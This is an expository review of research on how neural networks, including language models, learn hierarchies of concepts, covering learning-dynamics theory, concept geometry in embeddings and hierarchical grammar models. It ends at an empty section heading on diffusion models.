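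Suppose one property is +1 for both animals (canary and salmon) and −1 for both plants (oak and rose). Another n properties are +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants, and a further n separate the oak from the rose in the same way. The squared singular value of each contrast is the number of items it covers multiplied by the number of properties with that pattern, which gives 4 × 1 for animals against plants and 2 × n for canary against salmon. These are equal when n = 2, but when n = 3 the network learns the narrow contrast at 2.2τ, before the broad one at 2.6τ (again with ε = 0.01).

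Saxe and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", faster than broader names such as "animal" or narrower ones such as "robin". They add that this pattern need not conflict with evidence that infants separate broad categories first, because the naming experiments usually involve older children and adults.

A similar product determines whether the network learns a category at all when the data are noisy. Suppose that Kₒ items out of Nₒ tend to share K_f properties out of N_f. Members of the category have each of these properties with probability p, while the background probability is q. The network recovers the category only if

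[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1.

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor equal to 1, the network can detect a category of 40 items only if they share at least 32 properties, and a category of 20 items only if they share at least 64. A narrow category must therefore be more distinctive than a broad one for the network to detect it.

This may also explain why real groups of ImageNet classes had such an advantage over random groups of the same size in the experiment by Malashin and colleagues. The members of a random group share few properties that other items lack, so the group has no strong mode of its own and the network has to learn its classes separately.

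The amount of evidence is harder to separate from breadth. C is an average over training examples, so an association that appears twice as often contributes twice as much to it. In this theory, breadth has no further effect once the strength of every association is fixed.

### Rich and lazy training

The result also depends on how training starts. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and initial weights that are small and similar in size across the two layers. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for layers whose weights start at different sizes.

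The equations for c and d keep the difference d² − c² constant throughout training. Call this constant g. When g is zero, the modes follow the S-shaped curves and the strongest comes first. When g is large, d stays close to √g, and the equation for c becomes τ dc/dt ≈ √g(s − √g c). The total strength a ≈ √g c therefore grows as

a ≈ s(1 − e^(−gt/τ)).

The exponent no longer depends on the singular value, as in the single-layer network. The same is true when c is large instead. All modes then develop together, whether broad or narrow.

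Researchers call the first case the rich regime and the second the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the network's internal representation changes to suit the task. In the lazy regime, it changes very little, and the network mostly learns to combine the features that its random starting weights provide. Large starting weights in both layers also produce lazy training.

Dominé and colleagues trained networks from both regimes on a hierarchy of living things. When the layers started in balance, the similarities between items' hidden-layer representations matched the hierarchy. When one layer started with much larger weights than the other, that layer stayed almost unrelated to the task, and the layer with smaller weights learned the hierarchy only faintly.

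They then taught a trained network a new property of one item, keeping its other weights fixed, and tested whether the network extended it to related items. It did if the layers had started in balance or the output layer had started larger, but not if the input layer had started larger. Once training has converged, all these networks compute the same function on the original items, so their answers about those items can't show whether they represent the broad categories internally.

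It's hard to tell from the starting weights alone which regime a practical network is in. Dominé and colleagues show that a standard way of choosing random weights approximately meets their condition in very wide networks. But they note that in nonlinear networks, a larger output layer can speed up the learning of new features instead of preventing it. The shape of the network also matters. Some networks begin in the lazy regime and enter the rich regime later.

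### A different optimizer can remove the order

Plain gradient descent is one of several ways to use the loss to update the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a newer optimizer whose users include the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Before each step, Muon adjusts the proposed change to a weight matrix so that the change's nonzero singular values are all approximately 1. Strong and weak modes therefore receive steps of about the same size.

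In a simplified version without momentum, c and d both grow at a constant speed from near zero. After time t, a mode's strength is proportional to t², so it reaches its final value s after a time proportional to √s. For the four living things, the times are in the ratio 1.6 to 1.3 to 1.0, and the narrowest contrasts finish first. Until then all the modes are equally strong, so the network never goes through a stage where it can tell animals from plants but not canaries from salmon.

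Dragutinović and colleagues tested the idea in a nonlinear image classifier. They added a bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits. The pixel's position revealed the correct answer, so the network could use either the pixel or the digit's shape. The network relied on shape alone for much longer under gradient descent than under full Muon, where it began to use both early. When they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage over full Muon on pictures without the pixel, because its early preference was for the stronger signal, which was not always the shape.

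In another experiment, a linear network had to map several encodings of the same four numbers to the same outputs. When trained with gradient descent, it found the shared structure and handled combinations of encodings and outputs it had never seen, but when trained with simplified Muon, it learned the training combinations perfectly and failed on new ones. Learning strong patterns before weak ones may therefore help a network find what different examples have in common, at least in small cases like this. Neither exact result covers Adam, which was for years the default optimizer for deep networks.

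### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Many nonlinear networks with small starting weights also learn in steps. The loss stays level for a while, drops sharply and levels off again. During each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but still slopes downwards in some directions.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, described this process for networks with two layers. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction in which it would best reduce the remaining error. The quantity it increases, its utility, is

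U = average over x of f(x) · r(x),

where f(x) is what the neuron would add to the output and r(x) is the part of the correct answer that the active neurons still miss. The neuron also grows, faster if its utility is high. When the first neuron becomes large enough to matter, the loss drops and the active neurons adjust together. This leaves a new remaining error, and the race among the dormant neurons starts again.

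This procedure predicts that the linear network learns its modes in the familiar order, from strongest to weakest. It also predicts the order when the inputs are correlated. Kunin and colleagues state this second prediction as a conjecture and support it with simulations.

Kunin and colleagues' nonlinear example is addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network receives two numbers, each encoded as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, and must output the pattern shifted by their sum. Its neurons square their inputs. They showed that the network learns the waves that make up the pattern one at a time, from largest to smallest. In a test with p = 20 and waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, training closely followed the prediction. But each wave spans all the numbers, so none is a broad category containing the others. As in the linear network, strong patterns are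 learned first, but whether they are also broad depends on the data.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to convolutional networks and to networks with attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different words. In this theory, networks learn simple solutions first, where a simple solution is one that a few hidden units can express. Simplicity in this sense also differs from breadth, because a classifier might need only one unit to recognise zebras by their stripes but many to recognise animals.

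The theory is less complete for deeper networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how gradient descent leaves the first saddle point when the weights start small. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so the deeper layers initially favour a single pattern. This result covers only the beginning of training, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of the sequence in deep networks as an open problem.

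### Smooth functions and broad categories

Another line of research explains the order of learning by smoothness. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency ones last, even when amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. This tendency to learn slowly varying functions first is called spectral bias.

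The result seems to conflict with the rule that networks learn the strongest pattern first, since amplitude did not affect the order here. The lazy regime suggests one way to reconcile them. In a single-layer network with correlated inputs, each part of the error shrinks as e^(−κt/τ), where κ is the variance of the inputs in the corresponding direction. A larger target means more error to remove, but the network removes the same fraction of it in the same time.

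Infinitely wide lazy networks behave similarly, except that κ comes from the network's kernel, a measure of how similarly the untrained network treats two inputs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that the kernels of common architectures strongly favour simple functions. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that learning a function of frequency k takes time proportional to k², so a function with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn. Rahaman's network was neither infinitely wide nor necessarily lazy, so this can only be part of the explanation. Rahaman and colleagues point out that fast variation requires large weights, and gradient descent builds these up gradually.

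They also found signs of spectral bias on handwritten digits. They added waves to the correct answers as noise and measured how well the network predicted the original answers for new images. Slow waves hurt its performance because the network learned them early, along with the real task. Fast waves did little harm to its best performance, which it reached before fitting them.

A broad category can still be a rapidly varying function of the input. Breadth concerns which inputs a category includes, while smoothness concerns how quickly the output changes as the input moves. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, and a string belongs to the category if an odd number of k chosen bits equal 1. Half of all strings belong, the same share as for the category of strings whose first bit is 1, but flipping any one of the k bits changes whether a string belongs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), reviewing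 earlier work, reports that standard networks need about n^O(k) steps to learn such a rule, a number that rises steeply with k.

A smooth function can also distinguish a narrow category. If 1% of the inputs lie far from all the others, a function that rises gradually across the gap can separate them.

The arrangement of the inputs can also change which functions are smooth. Rahaman and colleagues studied data that lie on a curve or surface within the input space. They found that when the curve or surface has a complicated shape, networks more easily learn functions that vary rapidly along it. For example, if a wavy curve circles a central point, the distance from that point rises and falls many times along the curve but changes only gradually across the plane.

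For images, "frequency" can also describe the content of the image itself, which *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) distinguishes from the frequency of the learned function. Large blurred shapes are low-frequency content, and fine texture is high-frequency content. Malashin and colleagues were testing these image frequencies when they found that early accuracy on broad groups depended on fine detail. Their result does not count against spectral bias, because a smooth function could still depend on texture. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists low frequency as one of several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent.

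The linear theory connects smoothness and breadth in that the network learns the strongest modes first, and the similarities among the items determine what those modes look like. When items form a ring and neighbours have similar properties, the modes are waves around the ring, and the strongest vary most slowly. When items form a tree, the modes are contrasts between branches, and the strongest are usually the broadest. For a language model, the similarities have to come from text, for instance from which words occur together.

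## How does text give language models a hierarchy of concepts?

Words that are close together in a taxonomy also tend to appear close together in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", after allowing for how common each word is. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart, shows that this regularity alone can arrange word vectors into a hierarchy, even if nothing in the model is designed to represent one. In their theory, broad concepts come first in the sense that they have the largest modes, not that the model learns them earlier in training.

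### From word counts to a tree

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns occur within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of a pair and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the probabilities of its two words. The strength of their association is then

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This measure is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 2/3 when they appear together twice as often as that. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the WordNet tree. The fitted curve is 1.967 e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. On this curve, a word and its parent category appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, two words with the same parent about 1.2 times as often, and words three steps apart about 1.05 times as often. Individual pairs vary around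 these averages.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single vector. The dot products of these vectors approximately reproduce the table M, and a word2vec embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest modes of M. Since M is symmetric, these modes are eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each measures its strength.

The theory assumes a perfectly regular tree in which the association between two words depends only on their distance. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves every distance unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each mode either treats all words on the same level alike or contrasts the two branches below one word. The table for contrasts high in the tree contains the table for contrasts lower down as one of its corners. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is at least as large as that of such a corner, so the main contrast between broad branches is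 at least as strong as the main contrast between narrow ones.

One example hierarchy has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those. With the fitted curve, the four strongest modes are as follows.

| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words together | 3.47 |
| Plant branch against animal branch | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
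| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

A two-dimensional embedding keeps only the first two modes, so it separates plants from animals but gives "bird" and "fish" the same vector. A four-dimensional embedding can distinguish all four narrowest words. The number of dimensions therefore limits how fine a taxonomy the vectors can represent.

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on real words by sampling thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and measuring how much the strongest modes of the words' vectors overlapped with the predicted modes. They used word2vec vectors and vectors from the unembedding matrix (the output matrix) of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Both sets matched the predictions much better than vectors assigned to the wrong words. They also matched better than the same 15 vectors with their positions in the tree shuffled, so the result doesn't come merely from choosing 15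 related words.

### Which words can follow

A language model learns to predict the next token from the preceding context, not to count neighbouring words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses this task with a different table, which has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. The paper centres the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. If n of the V words in the vocabulary can follow a context, the entries in its column become 1 − n/V for those words and −n/V for the rest.

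The table doesn't record how often each word follows a context. In the theory, the gap between the scores of possible and impossible words grows without limit as training continues, while the score differences among possible words stay finite. Eventually this gap dominates the geometry.

The earlier table of robin, trout, pine and tulip can serve as an example if each property becomes a context, such as "The organism that moves is the". Any of the four words can follow "The organism that grows is the", so centring turns that column into zeros. Centring also removes the mode that weighted all four species equally. The strongest remaining mode contrasts animals with plants and has a singular value of √3. The next two modes contrast individual species, and each has a singular value of 1.

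Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that the network's word vectors and context vectors approach this table's modes in direction, even though the network never constructs the table. Their argument requires at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, which most language models don't have. They also treat the vector for each context as freely adjustable, although a real network has to compute it from the words.

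If squared error replaces the usual loss, the learning equations become those of Saxe and colleagues, so stronger modes develop earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar order in a two-layer transformer, which had learned the broad classes "animals" and "plants" by epoch 20 but developed narrower ones, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200.

### Combining signs

Each mode gives every word a positive or negative number. In the example with organisms, the words with one sign on the first mode are the animals. Also requiring a particular sign on the second mode narrows the animals to mammals, and requiring one on the fourth narrows the mammals to felines. With p modes there are 2^p combinations of signs, and each defines a possible category. The choice of which side is positive is arbitrary, because flipping a mode's signs for both words and contexts leaves the table unchanged.

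Adding a condition can only shrink a set, so nesting alone is not evidence of a hierarchy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined whether the smaller sets are meaningful, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They calculated the modes directly from the table of possible next words, without training a model.

Single modes were not interpretable, but combining the signs of the first five to seven revealed groups such as past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Adding more modes separated verbs into finer grammatical forms. Contexts also matched words with the same signs. For example, contexts ending in phrases like "want to" matched infinitive verbs, and those ending in "was so" matched adjectives.

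The TinyStories hierarchy was therefore mostly grammatical and did not resemble the animal taxonomy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to the small sample and the short contexts, which give more information about the next word's part of speech than about its meaning. They also found interpretable groups in the word vectors of GPT-2, which learned from much more varied text. But seven signs allow 128 combinations, and a few interpretable examples don't show how many of the others are meaningful.

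### Parent and child directions

If a model has separate vectors for "animal" and "bird", there is a natural way for them to fit together. As Park and colleagues require, moving an activation along the "animal" vector should not change the odds between two animals. This means that every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. From this they derive that the "bird" vector equals the "animal" vector plus a remainder at right angles to it:

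(v_bird − v_animal) · v_animal = 0.

For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), then "bird" could be (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, because they share the "animal" part. The parent's vector is at a right angle to what the child adds to it, such as (0, 1, 0) for "bird", but not to the child's whole vector.

A model's score for a token is the dot product of an activation and that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Stretching the space of rows changes the angles between them, but a compensating change to the activations keeps every prediction the same, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine those angles. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles after whitening the rows, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

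"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. For most noun categories in Gemma, words left out of the estimate projected onto the category's vector almost as strongly as the words used for it, while random words projected close to zero. When the model's word vectors were shuffled among the words, the left-out words also projected close to zero.

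They also calculated the effect of moving from "plant" towards "animal". This multiplied the odds of animal words over plant words by about 170 and left the odds of mammal words over reptile words unchanged on average. But the separation between levels is approximate, because the odds changed by a factor of more than three for a mammal–reptile pair one standard deviation from the average. This calculation uses only the output matrix, so it doesn't show how earlier layers arrive at "animal" or "plant".

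### Could the right angles be an accident?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these right angles would appear almost regardless of what the model had learned. It found the same pattern for categories of unrelated objects and for an untrained, random unembedding matrix. It also found vectors for joy and sadness nearly at right angles, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. This result is weaker evidence, because opposites often occur in similar contexts, so a model trained on text might not place them far apart.

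The critique gives two reasons. First, random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With n dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Second, whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular, and can make them all exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as words. For example, suppose six letters have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and someone decides that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If the "blegg" vector is the average of its three members, its dot products with the "lant" vector and with itself are both 1/3. The difference between "lant" and "blegg" is therefore exactly perpendicular to "blegg", so these nonsense categories pass the test.

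However, high dimension alone can't explain the result. If the parent and child vectors were independent random vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) would be about −0.71, because the parent is subtracted. Park and colleagues did find cosines far from zero when they replaced the true parent with a random category.

The "blegg" example works because the child's words are also used to estimate the parent. Park and colleagues partly removed this overlap by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words. The cosine then moved to about −0.2 with shuffled rows but stayed near zero with the real rows. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, category vectors are plain averages, and the child has half of the parent's words, sampling 70% of each gives an expected cosine of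 about −0.24.

A right angle alone therefore doesn't show that a category is meaningful, as the critics argue and as Park acknowledged for random nested sets. The better evidence is that the vectors also fit words that weren't used to estimate them. Unlike the words in a nonsense category, words in a real category share something that the model's rows reflect.

The choice of whitening has less support. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. It gave a better match than unwhitened vectors in 50.3% of comparisons, while a control that stretched the vectors by the same amounts in random directions did so in 51.0%. This is evidence against a special role for the whitened space in translation between languages, but the test didn't cover parent and child categories.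 The order of modes from broad to narrow doesn't depend on whitening, since Nava and Wyart found it in Gemma's rows with and without this step.

Nava and Wyart also applied Park's test to artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve of co-occurrence against distance. The differences between child and parent were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not when the researchers substituted random parents. The pattern can therefore be real without showing that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. This doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry comes only from co-occurrence, but it means the right angles need no further explanation.

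### Hierarchies inside the layers

The evidence on right angles comes from the output matrix and from categories of single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal layers and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They studied five domains (locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms) in two Llama models and two Qwen3 models.

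Linear hierarchical encoding approximates the model's own computation with a linear map from child to parent. Given "Osaka is part of", the method measures how small changes in the activation for "Osaka" affect the later activation for "Japan". Averaging these measurements over many examples gives the map, and a partial inverse of the map gives a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". A separate map is trained for each level of the hierarchy and tested on branches left out of training. For example, maps trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania were tested on places in Asia and Africa.

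They then measured how often the best-matching direction identified the correct parent and how often an intervention changed the model's prediction. To intervene on "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" and added the one for Germany. The intervention succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table compares two of the four models on examples that all four completed correctly.

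| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, correct parent | Llama 3.1 8B, successful intervention | Qwen3 14B, correct parent | Qwen3 14B, successful intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

The correct parent was about as easy to read with a probe from the larger Qwen3 model as from Llama, but interventions on organisms and persons worked much less often in Qwen3. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations driving Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. Inaccurate directions could also explain the failed interventions. In either case, relying on the probe alone would have given a misleading picture of what the model uses.

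Broad categories weren't always easier to read than narrow ones. The method correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but also placed it among fish instead of mammals. For the Chinese city of Leping, it chose the wrong country, India, but the right region, Eastern Asia. Each level has its own map, so the answers at different levels can contradict each other.

Sakata and colleagues then varied how many dimensions the inverted map could use. Accuracy and intervention success were highest at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions hold the directions for a whole domain, so their number doesn't measure the size of a single concept.

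The dimensions differed between domains. A map trained on one domain could often identify parents in another, but interventions succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Concepts were still arranged similarly within these different subspaces. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the clouds of points and found an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text collections. This comparison may exaggerate the similarity, because the researchers had passed only the hierarchical concepts through the learned maps.

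### Meaning that depends on context

A co-occurrence matrix has one row per word, however many meanings the word has. "Bat" belongs with animals in one sentence and with sports equipment in another, but both meanings share a row. Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words from their analysis for this reason. Their theory also assumes that the association between words weakens with their distance in the taxonomy, and doesn't explain why people write in a way that produces this pattern.

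A language model can represent the two meanings of "bat" separately because it computes a new activation for the word in each sentence. When Nava and Wyart tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, the predicted hierarchy was still detectable but much weaker than in the output matrix. They used isolated words as input, so the test couldn't show how the surrounding sentence affects which branch of the hierarchy an ambiguous word belongs to.

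Acharya and colleagues found another reason not to assume that activations have the same geometry as the output matrix. They studied 27 concepts, including verb tense, male and female, and countries and their capitals. The differences between the corresponding rows of the output matrix lay mostly in directions where the rows vary a lot, but in the activations, the same concepts lay mostly in directions where the output matrix's rows vary little. Although most of these concepts are contrasts between pairs of words rather than nested categories, a theory that derives the hierarchy from the strongest modes of word vectors may not carry over directly to activations.

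The table of possible next words includes context, since "She fed the bat" and "She swung the bat" have separate columns. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis let the vector for each column take whatever value reduces the loss. So their theory can describe where the vectors for known contexts should end up, but not how a transformer combines the words of a new sentence into a vector with the right meaning.

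## How do networks build large-scale variables from small parts?

To interpret a new sentence, a network needs variables that stand for several words at once, such as phrases and clauses. Similarly, an image classifier has to get from pixels to edges, eyes and faces. In such a hierarchy, a coarser variable summarises a larger stretch of the input. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied how networks find these variables, using artificial data in which the researchers knew every level of the hierarchy.

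### A grammar with hidden symbols

The random hierarchy model generates each input from its label. The label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and after L rounds the result is a string of s^L tokens. Every symbol has m possible expansions, all equally likely. No two symbols share an expansion, so a string determines the symbols above it. The rules are chosen at random once and then stay fixed. The network receives only the tokens and the label.

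Here is a small example with two levels, two symbols per expansion and two expansions per symbol.

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Label X | A B, or B A |
| Label Y | A A, or C B |
| A | 0 1, or 2 2 |
| B | 1 0, or 0 2 |
| C | 1 1, or 2 0 |

Label X might expand to A B, and then A to 2 2 and B to 1 0, which gives the string 2 2 1 0. A can also expand to 0 1, so 0 1 and 2 2 are synonyms, and swapping them never changes the label. A network coarse-grains the input when it replaces each pair with its hidden symbol. This reduces four variables to two and removes the difference between synonyms.

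The hidden symbols never appear in the data, but a network can infer them from the labels. The next table shows what share of the strings starting with each pair have label X.

| First pair | Share with label X | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 2 | 1/2 | A |
| 1 0 | 1 | B |
| 0 2 | 1 | B |
| 1 1 | 0 | C |
| 2 0 | 0 | C |

Synonyms have the same correlation with the label, because a pair affects the label only through its hidden symbol. Grouping the pairs by how often they go with X recovers A, B and C, which leaves the network four combinations of hidden symbols to learn instead of 16 strings. In this example, the grouping would not work for the second pair on its own, since every second pair goes with X half the time. But a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, can reuse what it learned from the first pair.

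### Deep and shallow networks

With few training examples, chance differences between synonyms hide the pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples a network needs by comparing signal with noise. For a given label, the L choices among m expansions can go m^L ways. These are spread over mv possible groups of s tokens, where v is the number of symbols at each level, so each group arises in about m^L/(mv) ways. Random variation in this number makes some groups more typical of a label than others, by a relative amount of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2). That is the signal. With P training examples and n labels, about P/(nmv) examples combine a given group with a given label, so the relative sampling noise is (P/(nmv))^(−1/2). The signal exceeds the noise when

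P > n m^L.

In experiments, the error of deep networks fell sharply at about the estimated n m^L examples, whatever the value of v. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings, which grows exponentially with string length. With eight labels, eight symbols per level, eight expansions per symbol and three levels of pairs, the estimate for a deep network is 4,096 examples, while there are about 16.8 million possible strings.

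To test whether the deep networks grouped synonyms, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between the activations for two unrelated inputs, so a ratio near 0 means the layer no longer distinguishes synonyms. The ratio fell towards 0 at about n m^L training examples, which is also where the error fell. The second layer and above became insensitive to synonyms at the lowest level, the third layer and above to those at the next level, and so on.

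All levels became insensitive at the same amount of data, so in this task parts come before wholes in the order of layers, but wholes don't take more data to learn than parts. The lowest level is the hardest to learn because it is farthest from the label. Once a network has found the lowest hidden symbols, the remaining grammar has one fewer level, and the existing data are enough to learn it.

The method depends on a correlation between small parts and the label. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed this correlation at every level, deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The simplest such rule labels a string by whether an odd number of its bits equal 1. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples.

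The original argument covers a single step of gradient descent in a simplified network. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole grammar from roughly m^L examples if it is trained one layer at a time. Their network's layout matches the tree, so the correct grouping of tokens is built in. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

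### Longer range with more data

In a language model, the next token can play the role of the label. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last token of each string from the others. Tokens that share a parent symbol are strongly correlated, and the correlation is weaker when their common ancestor is higher in the tree. Sampling noise hides the weaker correlations until there are enough examples, so a limited training set acts like a short context window, even if the network can read the entire string.

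To detect correlations between tokens whose common ancestor is at level ℓ, a network needs about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

examples. The power of m counts the choices between the common ancestor and the two tokens. One of the paper's experiments used 32 symbols per level, eight expansions per symbol and three levels of pairs. The formulas in the paper give the following values for it.

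| Preceding tokens the network can use | Examples needed | Average number of possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 32 |
| 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

The loss of three-layer transformers fell in steps that roughly matched these predictions. Memorising strings would take much more data, because there are about 67 million valid strings of eight tokens.

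Here, larger structures need more data than smaller ones. Cagnetta and Wyart confirmed this inside convolutional networks by changing the input. They either replaced a hidden symbol with another or kept the symbol and chose a new expansion for it. As the training set grew, the upper layers stopped responding first to new expansions of small structures and later to those of larger ones, but they continued to respond to changes in the hidden symbols.

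They also tested the idea on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls with the amount of text P as P^(−1/2), so the range of usable correlations should grow as P^(1/2.8), and ten times as much text should extend it by a factor of about 2.3. The theory correctly predicted how much text transformers with short context windows could use before their loss stopped improving. This supports the link between the amount of data and the usable range in real text, but it doesn't show that the transformers represented phrases or any other tree of hidden symbols.

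How much more data each level needs depends on how the network learns. According to Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, 2026), a network that has found the small structures can correlate tokens with those structures instead of with other tokens. Each further level then needs only m times as much data, rather than the m² times given by the formula above. They also studied networks that predict their own internal representations of missing parts of the input, as in the training method data2vec. The predictions and their targets then move up the tree together, so every level is about as easy to learn as the first. They proved that a clustering algorithm can learn all the hidden levels below the label from about v m³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, and found the same scaling in data2vec. Larger structures therefore need more data partly because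 of the training task, and not only because of the structure of the data.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks improved faster than transformers as the amount of data grew. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, which lets them use stronger correlations than transformers can.

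### Common and rare expansions

In the original model, all expansions of a symbol are equally likely, but in real text some words and phrases are far more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives the expansions at one level unequal frequencies. The k-th most common expansion has probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), so a larger a makes the frequencies more unequal.

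For classification with as many labels as symbols, an expansion with probability f needs about v m^(L−1)/f examples. A network therefore learns common expansions first, and its error falls gradually instead of suddenly. With enough data, the error declines as P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of training examples, so when a = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data. In next-token prediction, rare expansions also need more data, but the long-run rate at which the loss approaches its limit depends only on the hierarchy. Transformers trained with several values of a agreed with this prediction.

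Unequal frequencies can also lead a network to learn some larger structures before smaller ones. In the paper's formula for next-token prediction, moving up one level multiplies the data needed by m², while the rarest of m expansions needs m^(1+a) times as much data as the most common. If a is greater than 1, a network can detect some long-range effects of the most common expansions before the shorter-range effects of the rarest.

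### Parts and wholes, groups and subgroups

A network can learn small parts before large structures and still learn broad categories before narrow ones, because the way parts form wholes is separate from the way groups divide into subgroups. For example, it could learn to detect beaks and feathers before it can combine them into a whole bird, and use those parts to separate birds from vehicles before it can separate canaries from robins. This would fit the finding by Malashin and colleagues that early accuracy on broad groups of images depended on fine detail.

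The theory behind each order leaves out the other hierarchy. In the random hierarchy model, no label is a broader category than another. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the input already identifies the item, so the network has no parts to assemble. But in both theories, a network first learns the strongest patterns in the data. In a tree of categories these are usually the broad contrasts, and in a string generated by the grammar they are the correlations between nearby tokens. Neither theory predicts how the two orders combine when a network has to learn both hierarchies.

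### Training and generation in diffusion models

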